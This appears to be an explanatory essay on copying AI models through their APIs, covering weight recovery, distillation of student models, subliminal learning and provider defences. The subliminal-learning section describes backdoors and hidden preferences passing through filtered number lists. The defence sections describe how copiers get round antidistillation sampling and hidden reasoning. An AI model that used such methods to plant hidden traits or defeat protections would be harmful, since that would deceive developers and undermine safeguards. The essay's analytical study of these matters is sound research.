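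A program obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) examines an ideal version called a virtual black box. Someone who holds such a program can efficiently compute from it only what they could also compute by querying it. Even a virtual black box would not stop the three-query attack, because its definition allows queries.

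No general obfuscator can reach the ideal if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, on which much of cryptography depends). Barak and colleagues proved this by constructing programs whose original code anyone can efficiently reconstruct from any working version, however scrambled, but not from queries alone. For example, a program could accept other programs as input and print its secret when it receives one that behaves like itself. Anyone with a scrambled copy can then get the secret by running the copy on itself, which a customer of an online service can't do because they don't have the code.

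These programs are contrived, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that keeping a program on one's own server can protect secrets that no rewriting of its code could. A server that answers every query can still protect only what cannot be learned from its answers.

A provider can refuse suspicious queries. The 2020 attack on ReLU networks seems detectable because it sends long runs of closely spaced inputs. Attacks on logistic regression give a monitor less evidence. Tramèr and colleagues used random inputs and could send them in a single batch, because no query depended on an earlier answer. More generally, if honest customers' queries are enough to learn a model, a filter that sees only queries must either answer someone copying the model or refuse some honest customers.

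*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) addresses how much security anyone can prove for defences that work by observation. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers monitoring when the copier spreads queries over several accounts.

### Functions that resist learning

Some programs, however, may be infeasible to learn from their answers. Cryptographers have candidates for pseudorandom functions, which nobody can feasibly learn from queries. Such a function has a short secret key, and without the key no feasible computation can distinguish its answers from random ones, so a customer who had collected a million answers still could not predict the answer to a new query.

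Suppose the key and each answer are 128 bits long. A few answers will almost certainly fit only one key, so in a mathematical sense they determine the function. But there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys, and if the function is secure, no method of finding the right one is much faster than trying them all.

The theory of neural networks has the same gap between determining a function and finding it. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid units determine its architecture and weights, up to trivial changes such as reordering the units. His reconstruction requires exact knowledge of the function and some further assumptions, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* notes, but a customer has only a finite list of rounded answers.

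According to Barak and colleagues, even circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers can compute pseudorandom functions, under widely believed assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and switches on when the total passes a set level, so these circuits closely resemble small neural networks with on-off units. A method that could efficiently learn every such circuit from its answers would break the cryptography, so no efficient extraction attack can work on all of them as long as the assumptions hold.

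Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov would find it deeply surprising if neural networks, which are not built as ciphers, did so by accident. That expectation is reasonable for small networks, and their results support it, but it is weaker evidence about deep ones, where later attackers ran into obstacles that nobody had designed. Their paper also cites a theoretical result that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper. That result covers only learners restricted to statistical queries, which return averages over many examples, so it leaves open what an attacker with freely chosen queries could do.

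A useful model's answers are also predictable, unlike a pseudorandom function's. The model learned by finding patterns in examples, and another learner may find many of the same patterns in the model's answers. This helps someone who wants an approximate copy far more than someone who wants an exact one. For example, a model could answer as expected except when it receives one particular 128-bit code. A copy without this exception would agree with the original on every input anybody was likely to try.

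### What this means for large language models

None of the attacks described here recovers a complete transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from text alone. The attack on a commercial model used logits and recovered only the final matrix. The 100,000-weight digit classifier is about 70,000 times smaller than the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA.

Size is not the only obstacle to using the ReLU attacks on a chatbot. These attacks change an input by tiny amounts and measure tiny changes in the output, but a chatbot's customer must build inputs from a fixed vocabulary of tokens and receives words drawn partly at random. Large models also commonly run in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds off much of the detail that these measurements need. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the existing polynomial-time attacks as inapplicable to its 16-bit image networks,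 which are much simpler than a chatbot.

Newer attacks already relax some of the restrictions. Shen and colleagues cite attacks from 2026 on networks with other kinds of units and on one type of image network, although they list more complex architectures as an open problem for their own method.

The number of answers needed to recover a model's weights might not stop an attacker. Seven billion 16-bit weights amount to 112 billion bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits. If the weights could take any values, an attacker would need at least 7.5 billion tokens to determine them, or 7.5 million answers of a thousand tokens each. Real answers carry much less information per token, so the attacker would need more. But even with enough text, the attacker would still need a feasible way to compute the weights from it, which none of these attacks provides. Someone who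 only wants the model's abilities can train a student model on the text without recovering the weights.

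## How good are copies trained on ordinary answers?

Some student models trained on a stronger model's text have learned to imitate it fluently without gaining knowledge, while others have nearly matched it at contest mathematics. The training procedure was much the same in both cases, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in unusual detail.

### From prompts to a trained student

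Anyone training a student model first needs prompts. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 questions, more than half of them from one collection of mathematics problems. They sent each question to Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model whose API returned the model's reasoning along with its answer.

The team then removed failed requests and badly formatted text, followed by every question that the future student or a smaller model from the same family could already solve. From the remaining 24,496 questions they drew 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. A grading model judged only 53.6 per cent of the teacher's solutions to these 1,000 questions correct. The team kept the wrong solutions because they cared more about how the teacher reasoned than about its results.

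The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had published. Fine-tuning continues the training of such a model on new data. For a prompt $x$ and a stored reply made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A term in this sum is large when the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, so training pushes the student towards continuing each text as the teacher did. The whole run took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

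Many developers then continue with reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. The student attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In the version that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used for its own reasoning model, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, training weights that attempt by

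$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

A teacher's text helps by making a student's successes frequent enough to learn from. A student that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail every attempt in a group of 16 about 98 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 5 per cent, more than half of all such groups will contain a success.

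### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed that the results came close to the original. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of text. Its broad data set consisted of conversations that users had posted online, answers from a public research corpus and exchanges from public chat servers. The researchers did not need to query OpenAI's API to collect this data, so no control on the API could have stopped them.

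In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the same models before training. On Natural Questions, a test of facts about subjects in Wikipedia, the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights scored 20 before training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31.

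The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time without training on ChatGPT's answers, and the student did so 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the tone as authoritative in 57 per cent of LLaMA's outputs and 98 per cent of the student's. One sample answer from a student, about a machine-learning method, was completely wrong even though it had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview followed by a list of differences.

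Gudibande and colleagues also trained a student for just one test. They gave ChatGPT ten example questions, had it write 6,000 similar ones with answers, and fine-tuned the same LLaMA on those. The student's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT.

They reasoned that a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. A set of copied answers a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data can teach the model how to present what it knows, but adds little to that knowledge. They concluded that a developer gains more by starting the student from a better base model than by training it on more copied text.

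Copies can also keep some of their teacher's safeguards. The more ChatGPT text the students were trained on, the less toxic their output became, because they learned to refuse requests as ChatGPT did. But the researchers had not tried to remove refusals from the training data.

### Reasoning in plain view

The results of 2025 were much better. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and anyone who ran it could read the reasoning. DeepSeek also trained other models on R1's text. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on about 800,000 samples. The 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1.

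Reinforcement learning without a teacher improved the same base model less. DeepSeek got it to 47 per cent on that contest, and *DAPO* (2025) reports 50 per cent with an improved method. The model trained on R1's text scored more than 20 points higher than either.

Muennighoff and colleagues needed far less text. Training on their 1,000 carefully selected examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the same contest, AIME, from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. The score reached 56.7 when they made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. The Gemini teacher scored 60.0, which is one more problem solved. The student also improved from 84.0 to 93.0 on a broader set of mathematics problems and from 49.0 to 59.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Sets of 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave AIME scores roughly 30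 per cent lower. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000.

A larger student nearly closed the gap on AIME. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports a score of 79.2 per cent for a 72-billion-weight model that had only been fine-tuned, against 79.8 for R1. The model trailed R1 by 2.1 points on a coding test and by 5.8 on GPQA Diamond.

| Teacher | Student's base model | Training text | Test | Base | Student | Teacher |
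|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | LLaMA 13B | Broad conversations, answers only | Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 31 |
| ChatGPT | LLaMA 13B | 6,000 answers to similar questions | Natural Questions | 20 | 27 | 31 |
| Gemini Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples with reasoning | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | About 800,000 samples with reasoning | AIME 2024 | near 0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

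Visible reasoning is only one possible cause of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 results. The later students also started from much stronger base models, and their makers tested them mainly on mathematics, which was the main subject of the s1 data. Nobody varied these factors one at a time across the two periods. Both 2025 teachers showed their reasoning, which the leading commercial services now hide or summarise, so these scores don't show how well a student would do if trained on the same number of answers without reasoning.

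Results on later contests suggest that students' high scores don't come from having the contest problems in their training data. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student, released in January 2025, scored 43.1 per cent on the 2026 AIME, only slightly below its 46.5 on the 2024 contest. The model it started from scored 0.2.

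### Adding reinforcement learning

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning on a teacher's text, reinforcement learning, and the two in sequence, all on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always beat fine-tuning alone, and the combination beat both. They tried the combination only on student models with up to 3 billion weights.

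DeepSeek had found the opposite for its small models, which did better when trained to copy R1 than when trained by reinforcement learning. The most likely reason is that R1 was much stronger than its students, whereas the teacher Javaheri and colleagues mostly used was a 14-billion-weight model that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning on these questions.

Their measurements also show why it works to fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did more to improve how often a model solves a problem on its first attempt, while fine-tuning did more to improve how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts. The fine-tuning loss heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student learns to try many approaches, including some that it carries out badly. Reinforcement learning then concentrates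 on the approaches that succeed.

A serious copier would therefore probably use both, and a provider who tests a defence straight after fine-tuning may misjudge it. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that hurt the student after fine-tuning made little difference after reinforcement learning.

### What holds a copy back

The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". This description fits the 72-billion-weight student model's performance on AIME, but not the 2023 copies of ChatGPT.

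A weak base model is one obstacle to making a good copy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports AIME scores for students of different sizes trained on the 1,000 examples from *s1*. Students with 1.5 and 3 billion weights each scored 6.7 per cent, one with 7 billion scored 10.0, and one with 32 billion scored 36.7. The last figure is below the 50.0 that Muennighoff and colleagues measured, so these scores are best compared with each other. More training text can make up for some of the difference between sizes. DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion weights, trained on hundreds of times as many examples, scored 40.0 in the same comparison.

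The choice of prompts also limits what a student model learns. Training on answers to factual questions improved LLaMA's factual knowledge, but training on general conversation did not. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT on every kind of task from a weak base model would take a very diverse data set much closer in size to the pretraining data, and they doubted it would be worthwhile. A copier who starts with a strong base model has a smaller gap to close, and one who wants a single skill can get it with a few thousand prompts.

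Some answers reveal little about how the teacher reached them. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which carries at most 10 bits of information, so a thousand answers total just over a kilobyte. They could still serve as an answer key for reinforcement learning, but the student would have to find the methods itself.

A program or a proof is different because the answer contains most of the working. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a provider who left steps out of proofs would hurt honest researchers as much as copiers. Between these extremes, a student model may gain from reasoning that the answer omits. In an internal OpenAI study, students given the teacher's exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning than students given only what users see. But OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after further training,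 the students given the exact reasoning led only at the highest computing budget tested.

A student trained only to imitate a teacher is roughly limited by the teacher's ability, since it copies the teacher's mistakes too. Reinforcement learning can help the student exceed this limit on tasks where a program can check the answers, because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct rather than on whether it matches the teacher's.

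### What commercial models owe to copying

None of these experiments measures how much a particular commercial model gained from copying a competitor. That would require training the model again without the copied text and comparing the two versions, which only its developer could do.

Public statements on the subject are much less precise. Just Security quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models. It also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who called such theft "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. In these statements, neither man estimates how much distillation contributed.

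According to The Indian Express's *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers found in August 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on certain prompts. A DeepSeek model and an American one showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell. Even if researchers proved that Moonshot had trained on Claude's text, they still wouldn't know how good Kimi K3 would have been without it.

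### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student can also learn things that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told a teacher model to love an animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. When asked questions such as what its favourite animal was, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before the training and in up to 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves.

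The shared starting point matters a great deal. Cloud and colleagues explained why with a theoretical argument, which a simplified version makes clear. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change $\Delta$ in its weights, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how strongly each output of the base model responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$. If a student starts from the same base model and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the step is

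$$s = \eta J^\top J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the step's size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompts were about. Training on numbers can move the student towards all the traits that distinguish the teacher from the base model, including its preference for certain animals. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

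*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. However, it can also occur when they do not. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a family of small research models, to train thousands of students on number lists, along with controls that learned from unbiased teachers. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 per cent of the students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models had different initial weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 per cent did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. A few of these pairs still showed large effects, up to 61 points.

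Tang and colleagues also traced part of the signal to how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. They built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so the numbers had no connection with the prompt or with each other. These lists passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in a second model family, OLMo.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. The wolf preference largely disappeared when they tested the student with a different system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) from the one used in training. It was also strongest when they trained a moderate number of added weights, using a common shortcut called LoRA, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights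 of a much smaller model, so LoRA does not seem necessary.

An outsider copying a closed model usually has to start from a different base model, so strong transfer through numbers is unlikely on this evidence. The effect is a greater concern for a developer who distils its own models, or for a customer who fine-tunes a provider's model through its API, as Cloud and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Ordinary prose may also transfer more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

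Training can transfer more than preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites experiments that transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, and the ability to predict another neural network's outputs. A filter that searches for forbidden subjects finds nothing in a list of three-digit numbers. Researchers have begun to develop defences, but according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the existing ones work only if the defender already knows which trait to look for.

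## Does hiding reasoning and probabilities stop a copier?

A provider that sells answers cannot keep them from a copier, but it can withhold its model's token probabilities and reasoning, from which a student model learns more per query than from answers alone. Providers already do much of this without a release gate like Das's. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) notes that APIs widely offered log-probabilities early on, but that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. The APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini models return summaries instead of the full reasoning.

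### What one sampled token leaves out

Suppose a teacher is continuing the sentence "Take the tablets with" and has only three tokens to choose from. It gives "water" a probability of 0.7, "food" 0.2 and "milk" 0.1. A customer who sees the full distribution learns that "food" was twice as likely as "milk". A customer who sees only text gets one of the three words, usually "water", and can't tell the probabilities from that word.

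The argument for training on the full distribution comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The probabilities of the teacher's second and third choices show which options it treats as similar. (Distillation itself is older. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, trace the idea back at least to Schmidhuber.)

The difference shows up in each training step. If the teacher gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, training on the full distribution reduces

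$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

and pushes the student's logit for each token up or down in proportion to $p_i - q_i$. When the student sees only a sampled token, the calculation uses 1 for that token and 0 for the others in place of the true probabilities. A student that starts with a probability of one third for each word gets these pushes:

| What the student sees | "water" | "food" | "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|
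| The full distribution | +0.37 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| "water" (70% of samples) | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| "food" (20%) | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| "milk" (10%) | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

Training on a sample of "milk" moves the student away from "water", the teacher's most likely word. But the average of the three sampled rows, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly the top row. Sampled text therefore trains the student toward the same distribution as the full probabilities would, but with a lot of noise. Estimating the 0.7 by counting sampled words would take about 2,100 samples to bring the typical error down to one percentage point.

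A student learns from many similar sentences at once, so it does not need 2,100 versions of each one. Withholding the probabilities makes a copier collect more answers but does not limit what the student can learn from them. The students that came close to DeepSeek-R1 at contest mathematics learned from text alone.

When a provider hides the probabilities, developers can no longer use them in their software, for instance to flag low-probability answers. People who read answers in a chat window are unaffected.

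### Adding noise to the probabilities

A provider could keep offering probabilities but add a small random error to each one. In the example, it might report 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. This would do little to stop distillation. A sampled token gives only very noisy information about the distribution, yet students can learn from sampled tokens because the errors cancel out over many examples. Random errors of a few percentage points cancel out over far fewer examples.

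Noise added to the reported probabilities would have to be about as large as sampling error to make them about as uninformative as the text. For "water", the typical sampling error is 0.46. Probabilities that far off would be useless to an honest developer too. Noise works better against someone solving for a model's exact weights.

Errors that consistently mislead the student do not cancel out. Libon and colleagues cite a 2026 defence by Fang and colleagues that changes the logits with a learned transformation instead of random noise. Its test included a copier who could see log-probabilities, but this copier asked each question once and trained on the replies as received. The test therefore does not show how well the defence would work against someone who tried to undo the changes.

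### Exact reasoning or a summary?

A copier can gain more from hidden reasoning than from hidden probabilities, because the reasoning shows how the teacher broke a problem into steps. In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal study designed to measure how much extra cyber capability a student gains from a teacher's exact reasoning. The teacher worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI trained students from the same pretrained model on its output. Some students learned from the exact reasoning, and the others learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and interactions with software tools that a user normally sees.

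Training had two stages. After the first, supervised fine-tuning, the students with the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After the second, reinforcement learning, the results depended on test-time compute, the amount of computation a model may spend on answering. According to OKDiario, the student with the exact reasoning led only at the highest amount tested, and the other student did better at lower amounts.

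Asianet Newsable also reports that the advantage persisted at higher amounts of compute, but does not mention lower amounts. The blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the students with exact reasoning were ahead after both stages, but does not mention compute. The three accounts are compatible if O'Shei left out the compute condition. None of them gives scores, so they don't show how large the lead was at higher amounts of compute.

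According to OKDiario, OpenAI concludes that the results suggest protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive cyber capabilities. This is a fair reading for an attacker who can run the student with maximum computing power, as someone going after a valuable target might well do. For a copier with less computing power, training on the hidden reasoning would apparently have made the student worse, possibly because a student trained on long reasoning learns to reason at length and reaches its computing limit before it produces an answer.

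OpenAI ran the study on its own teacher model and has a commercial interest in keeping the reasoning hidden. The result supports that interest less than it could have, which is some reason to trust it. The comparison also measures only what exact reasoning adds to summaries, answers and tool use, not how much the summaries themselves revealed.

Javaheri and colleagues tested the summaries more directly, in mathematics. They used an open teacher model whose full reasoning they could see, and had another model summarise that reasoning. The summaries described every step and gave the key results but left out the full derivations. The researchers then trained one copy of a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the full reasoning and another on approximate reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from the summaries and answers.

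After fine-tuning, the student trained on the reconstructed reasoning did worse than the other student. After reinforcement learning, the two performed almost equally well on the two harder sets of test problems, and both did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the reconstructed reasoning sometimes made the student lose more of its existing ability.

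The same pattern held for two commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers could make that comparison because they had recovered the real hidden reasoning through a flaw, which they disclosed to the companies. Google had already closed the flaw in its Gemini models, so the researchers had only the reconstructed reasoning for Gemini Flash 3.6.

The reconstructions only had to help the student solve some problems that it could not solve before, because reinforcement learning then made those successes more reliable. They did not have to match what the teacher had written. A copier can therefore get most of the training value of the teacher's reasoning from a summary, even if the reasoning itself stays confidential.

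Both studies found that exact reasoning gives a copier an advantage over summaries after fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning shrinks this advantage. They differ on whether any of it remains. Javaheri and colleagues could apply reinforcement learning only to small students and tested only mathematics, whereas OpenAI's tasks were in programming and security. Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries to reveal just as much when a model works through a long task with tools, but they have not tested this. On the present evidence, a copier working from summaries needs some extra training and may lose some performance at the top of the range.

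Hiding reasoning also disadvantages honest users. O'Shei objects that customers are charged for the reasoning tokens and need them to check what a model did during long autonomous tasks. He concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it often shows the first sign that a process is going wrong. If customers cannot see it, the process may continue until it does damage. A good summary may preserve some of these warnings. Javaheri and colleagues also cite a report that summaries stop models from revealing memorised passwords and access keys.

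### Text that harms a student

Antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues, leaves the reasoning visible but changes how the teacher model samples its words. The resulting text is meant to read well and reach good answers, but make a model trained on it perform worse.

The provider does not know which student a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy model. For every possible next token $x$, the method asks how much one training step on that token would raise the proxy's loss $\ell$ on some chosen tasks, such as mathematics problems. If $\theta_P$ are the proxy's weights and $\eta$ is the size of the step, this is

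$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that training on the token does harm. The teacher, whose own probability for the token is $p_T(x)$, then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, with higher values making the choice more random, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. In the tablets example, suppose $\tau$ is 1 and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0.5 for "food" and zero for the other two words. The probabilities then change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09. "Water" is still the most likely word, but the teacher will write "food" more often.

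Calculating $\Delta$ directly would require a separate training step and a complete test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation. They compute once the direction $g$ in which a change to the proxy's weights raises its loss fastest, and store a second proxy that they have moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. The harm from a token is then roughly proportional to

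$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

The second proxy is a slightly damaged version of the first. If the second proxy assigns a token a higher probability than the first does, training on that token moves a model towards the same damage.

The provider still has to run both proxies for every token. In the experiments, the teacher had 7 billion weights and each proxy had 3 billion, so the two proxies together needed nearly as much computation as the teacher. With a much larger teacher, the proxies would account for a smaller share of the total computation.

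The student in these experiments was a Llama model and the proxy was a Qwen model, so the harm carries over to a model that the provider did not anticipate. With the defence on, the teacher could still get 70 per cent of the mathematics problems right, while training on its text left the student less accurate than before. Raising the temperature also makes the text worse for training, but it did the same damage only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

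Libon and colleagues estimate that the student's accuracy falls by about 40 per cent when the teacher's falls by 20 per cent, over the range of settings in which the teacher stays reasonably useful. The teacher's loss means that honest customers get more wrong answers for the same price. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

### Copiers who adapt

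The 40 per cent figure is for a copier who does not try to counter the defence. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 questions, but cleaned up the collected text before training. The altered text often contained repetitive passages, which are easy to spot. Removing them raised the student's accuracy significantly, without further queries to the teacher.

Training the student further weakens the defence too. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths to a teacher with 1.5 billion weights and trained a student with 0.5 billion on its text. The defence did damage the student after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning changed the picture:

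| Teacher's loss of performance | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 10% | almost level with a student trained on unaltered text |
| 30% | almost level with a student trained on unaltered text |
| 86% | still clearly worse |

At the two lower strengths, training on the altered text also left the student better than reinforcement learning alone would have. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but only because the teacher had become too bad to learn much from. These models are tiny by commercial standards. A defence tuned for a large teacher might hold up better, but a provider would need evidence of that before relying on it.

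Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result through theory and experiment in *The Distillation Game*. They treat the problem as a game between a teacher model that must stay useful and a student model that adapts. The student gives more weight to the examples likely to teach it the most. Libon and colleagues report that antidistillation defences are significantly less effective against such a student than the usual tests suggest.

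Many related defences have not faced a test of this kind. Some retrain the teacher to write less instructive text, while others rewrite its reasoning afterwards. TraceGuard, a 2026 defence of the second type, was published with a study of whether a copier could detect that it was in use, which is a different question from whether a copier could overcome it. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine defence configurations on mathematics, programming and conversation, again with a naive attacker, and acknowledged that a stronger one could make them less effective.

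Libon and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims that a defence works to describe the attacker it works against: how many queries the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and which features the API offers. The number of queries can be much larger than the number of questions, because good new questions are expensive to write and a copier can send an old one again. A defence may also work with one API and fail with another because their features differ. For example, DeepSeek lets customers write the beginning of the model's reply, while Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

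Similar defences have a poor record. Some protections against manipulated images and jailbreaks, and some for artists' work, looked sound when their designers tested them against a fixed attacker, but researchers then broke them. Libon and colleagues warn that a company or regulator that trusts such a test may neglect stronger measures and could end up worse protected than with no defence.

### Is a useful answer always useful for training?

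All these defences may be weak for the same reason. Allouah and colleagues observe that outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. A clear explanation shows a reader how to get from the question to the answer, and a student model can learn from the same steps. Removing those steps hurts both the reader and the student model, as with proofs.

The evidence supports this objection for explanatory text. After reinforcement learning, small student models trained on summaries that kept the main steps of a calculation did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning. Antidistillation sampling had a lasting effect on such students only at a strength that ruined the teacher model's performance.

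But an output's usefulness to a reader can differ from its usefulness for training. A bare numerical answer to a contest problem can satisfy a customer while teaching a student model very little. Token probabilities would save a copier a great deal of sampling, but most readers have no use for them. A release gate makes most sense in these cases, because a provider can withhold the reasoning or the probabilities with little loss to most customers.

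The difference can also favour the copier. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model that improved greatly even though many of its teacher's solutions were wrong. A wrong solution harms a customer who relies on it, but a student can still learn from its approach to the problem. A provider that degrades its answers may therefore lose its customers before it stops a copier.

In narrow fields, a provider can avoid this problem by refusing to answer. Anthropic blocks cybersecurity queries to its model Claude Fable 5, and Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that this stopped a rival developer's attempt to copy the model's cyber skills. They consider the trade-off sensible in that field. The example still confirms the objection, because the block protects the skill by denying it to honest security researchers as well. A provider that blocked programming or mathematics in the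 same way would have little left to sell.

A copier needs many more answers than a reader does. A mathematician may want one proof, while someone training a model to prove theorems wants thousands. A provider can't use this difference by changing individual answers, because the two may send the same request. It would have to look at many requests together, and copiers make that difficult by spreading theirs over many accounts.

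## Can limits on accounts and queries stop the collection?

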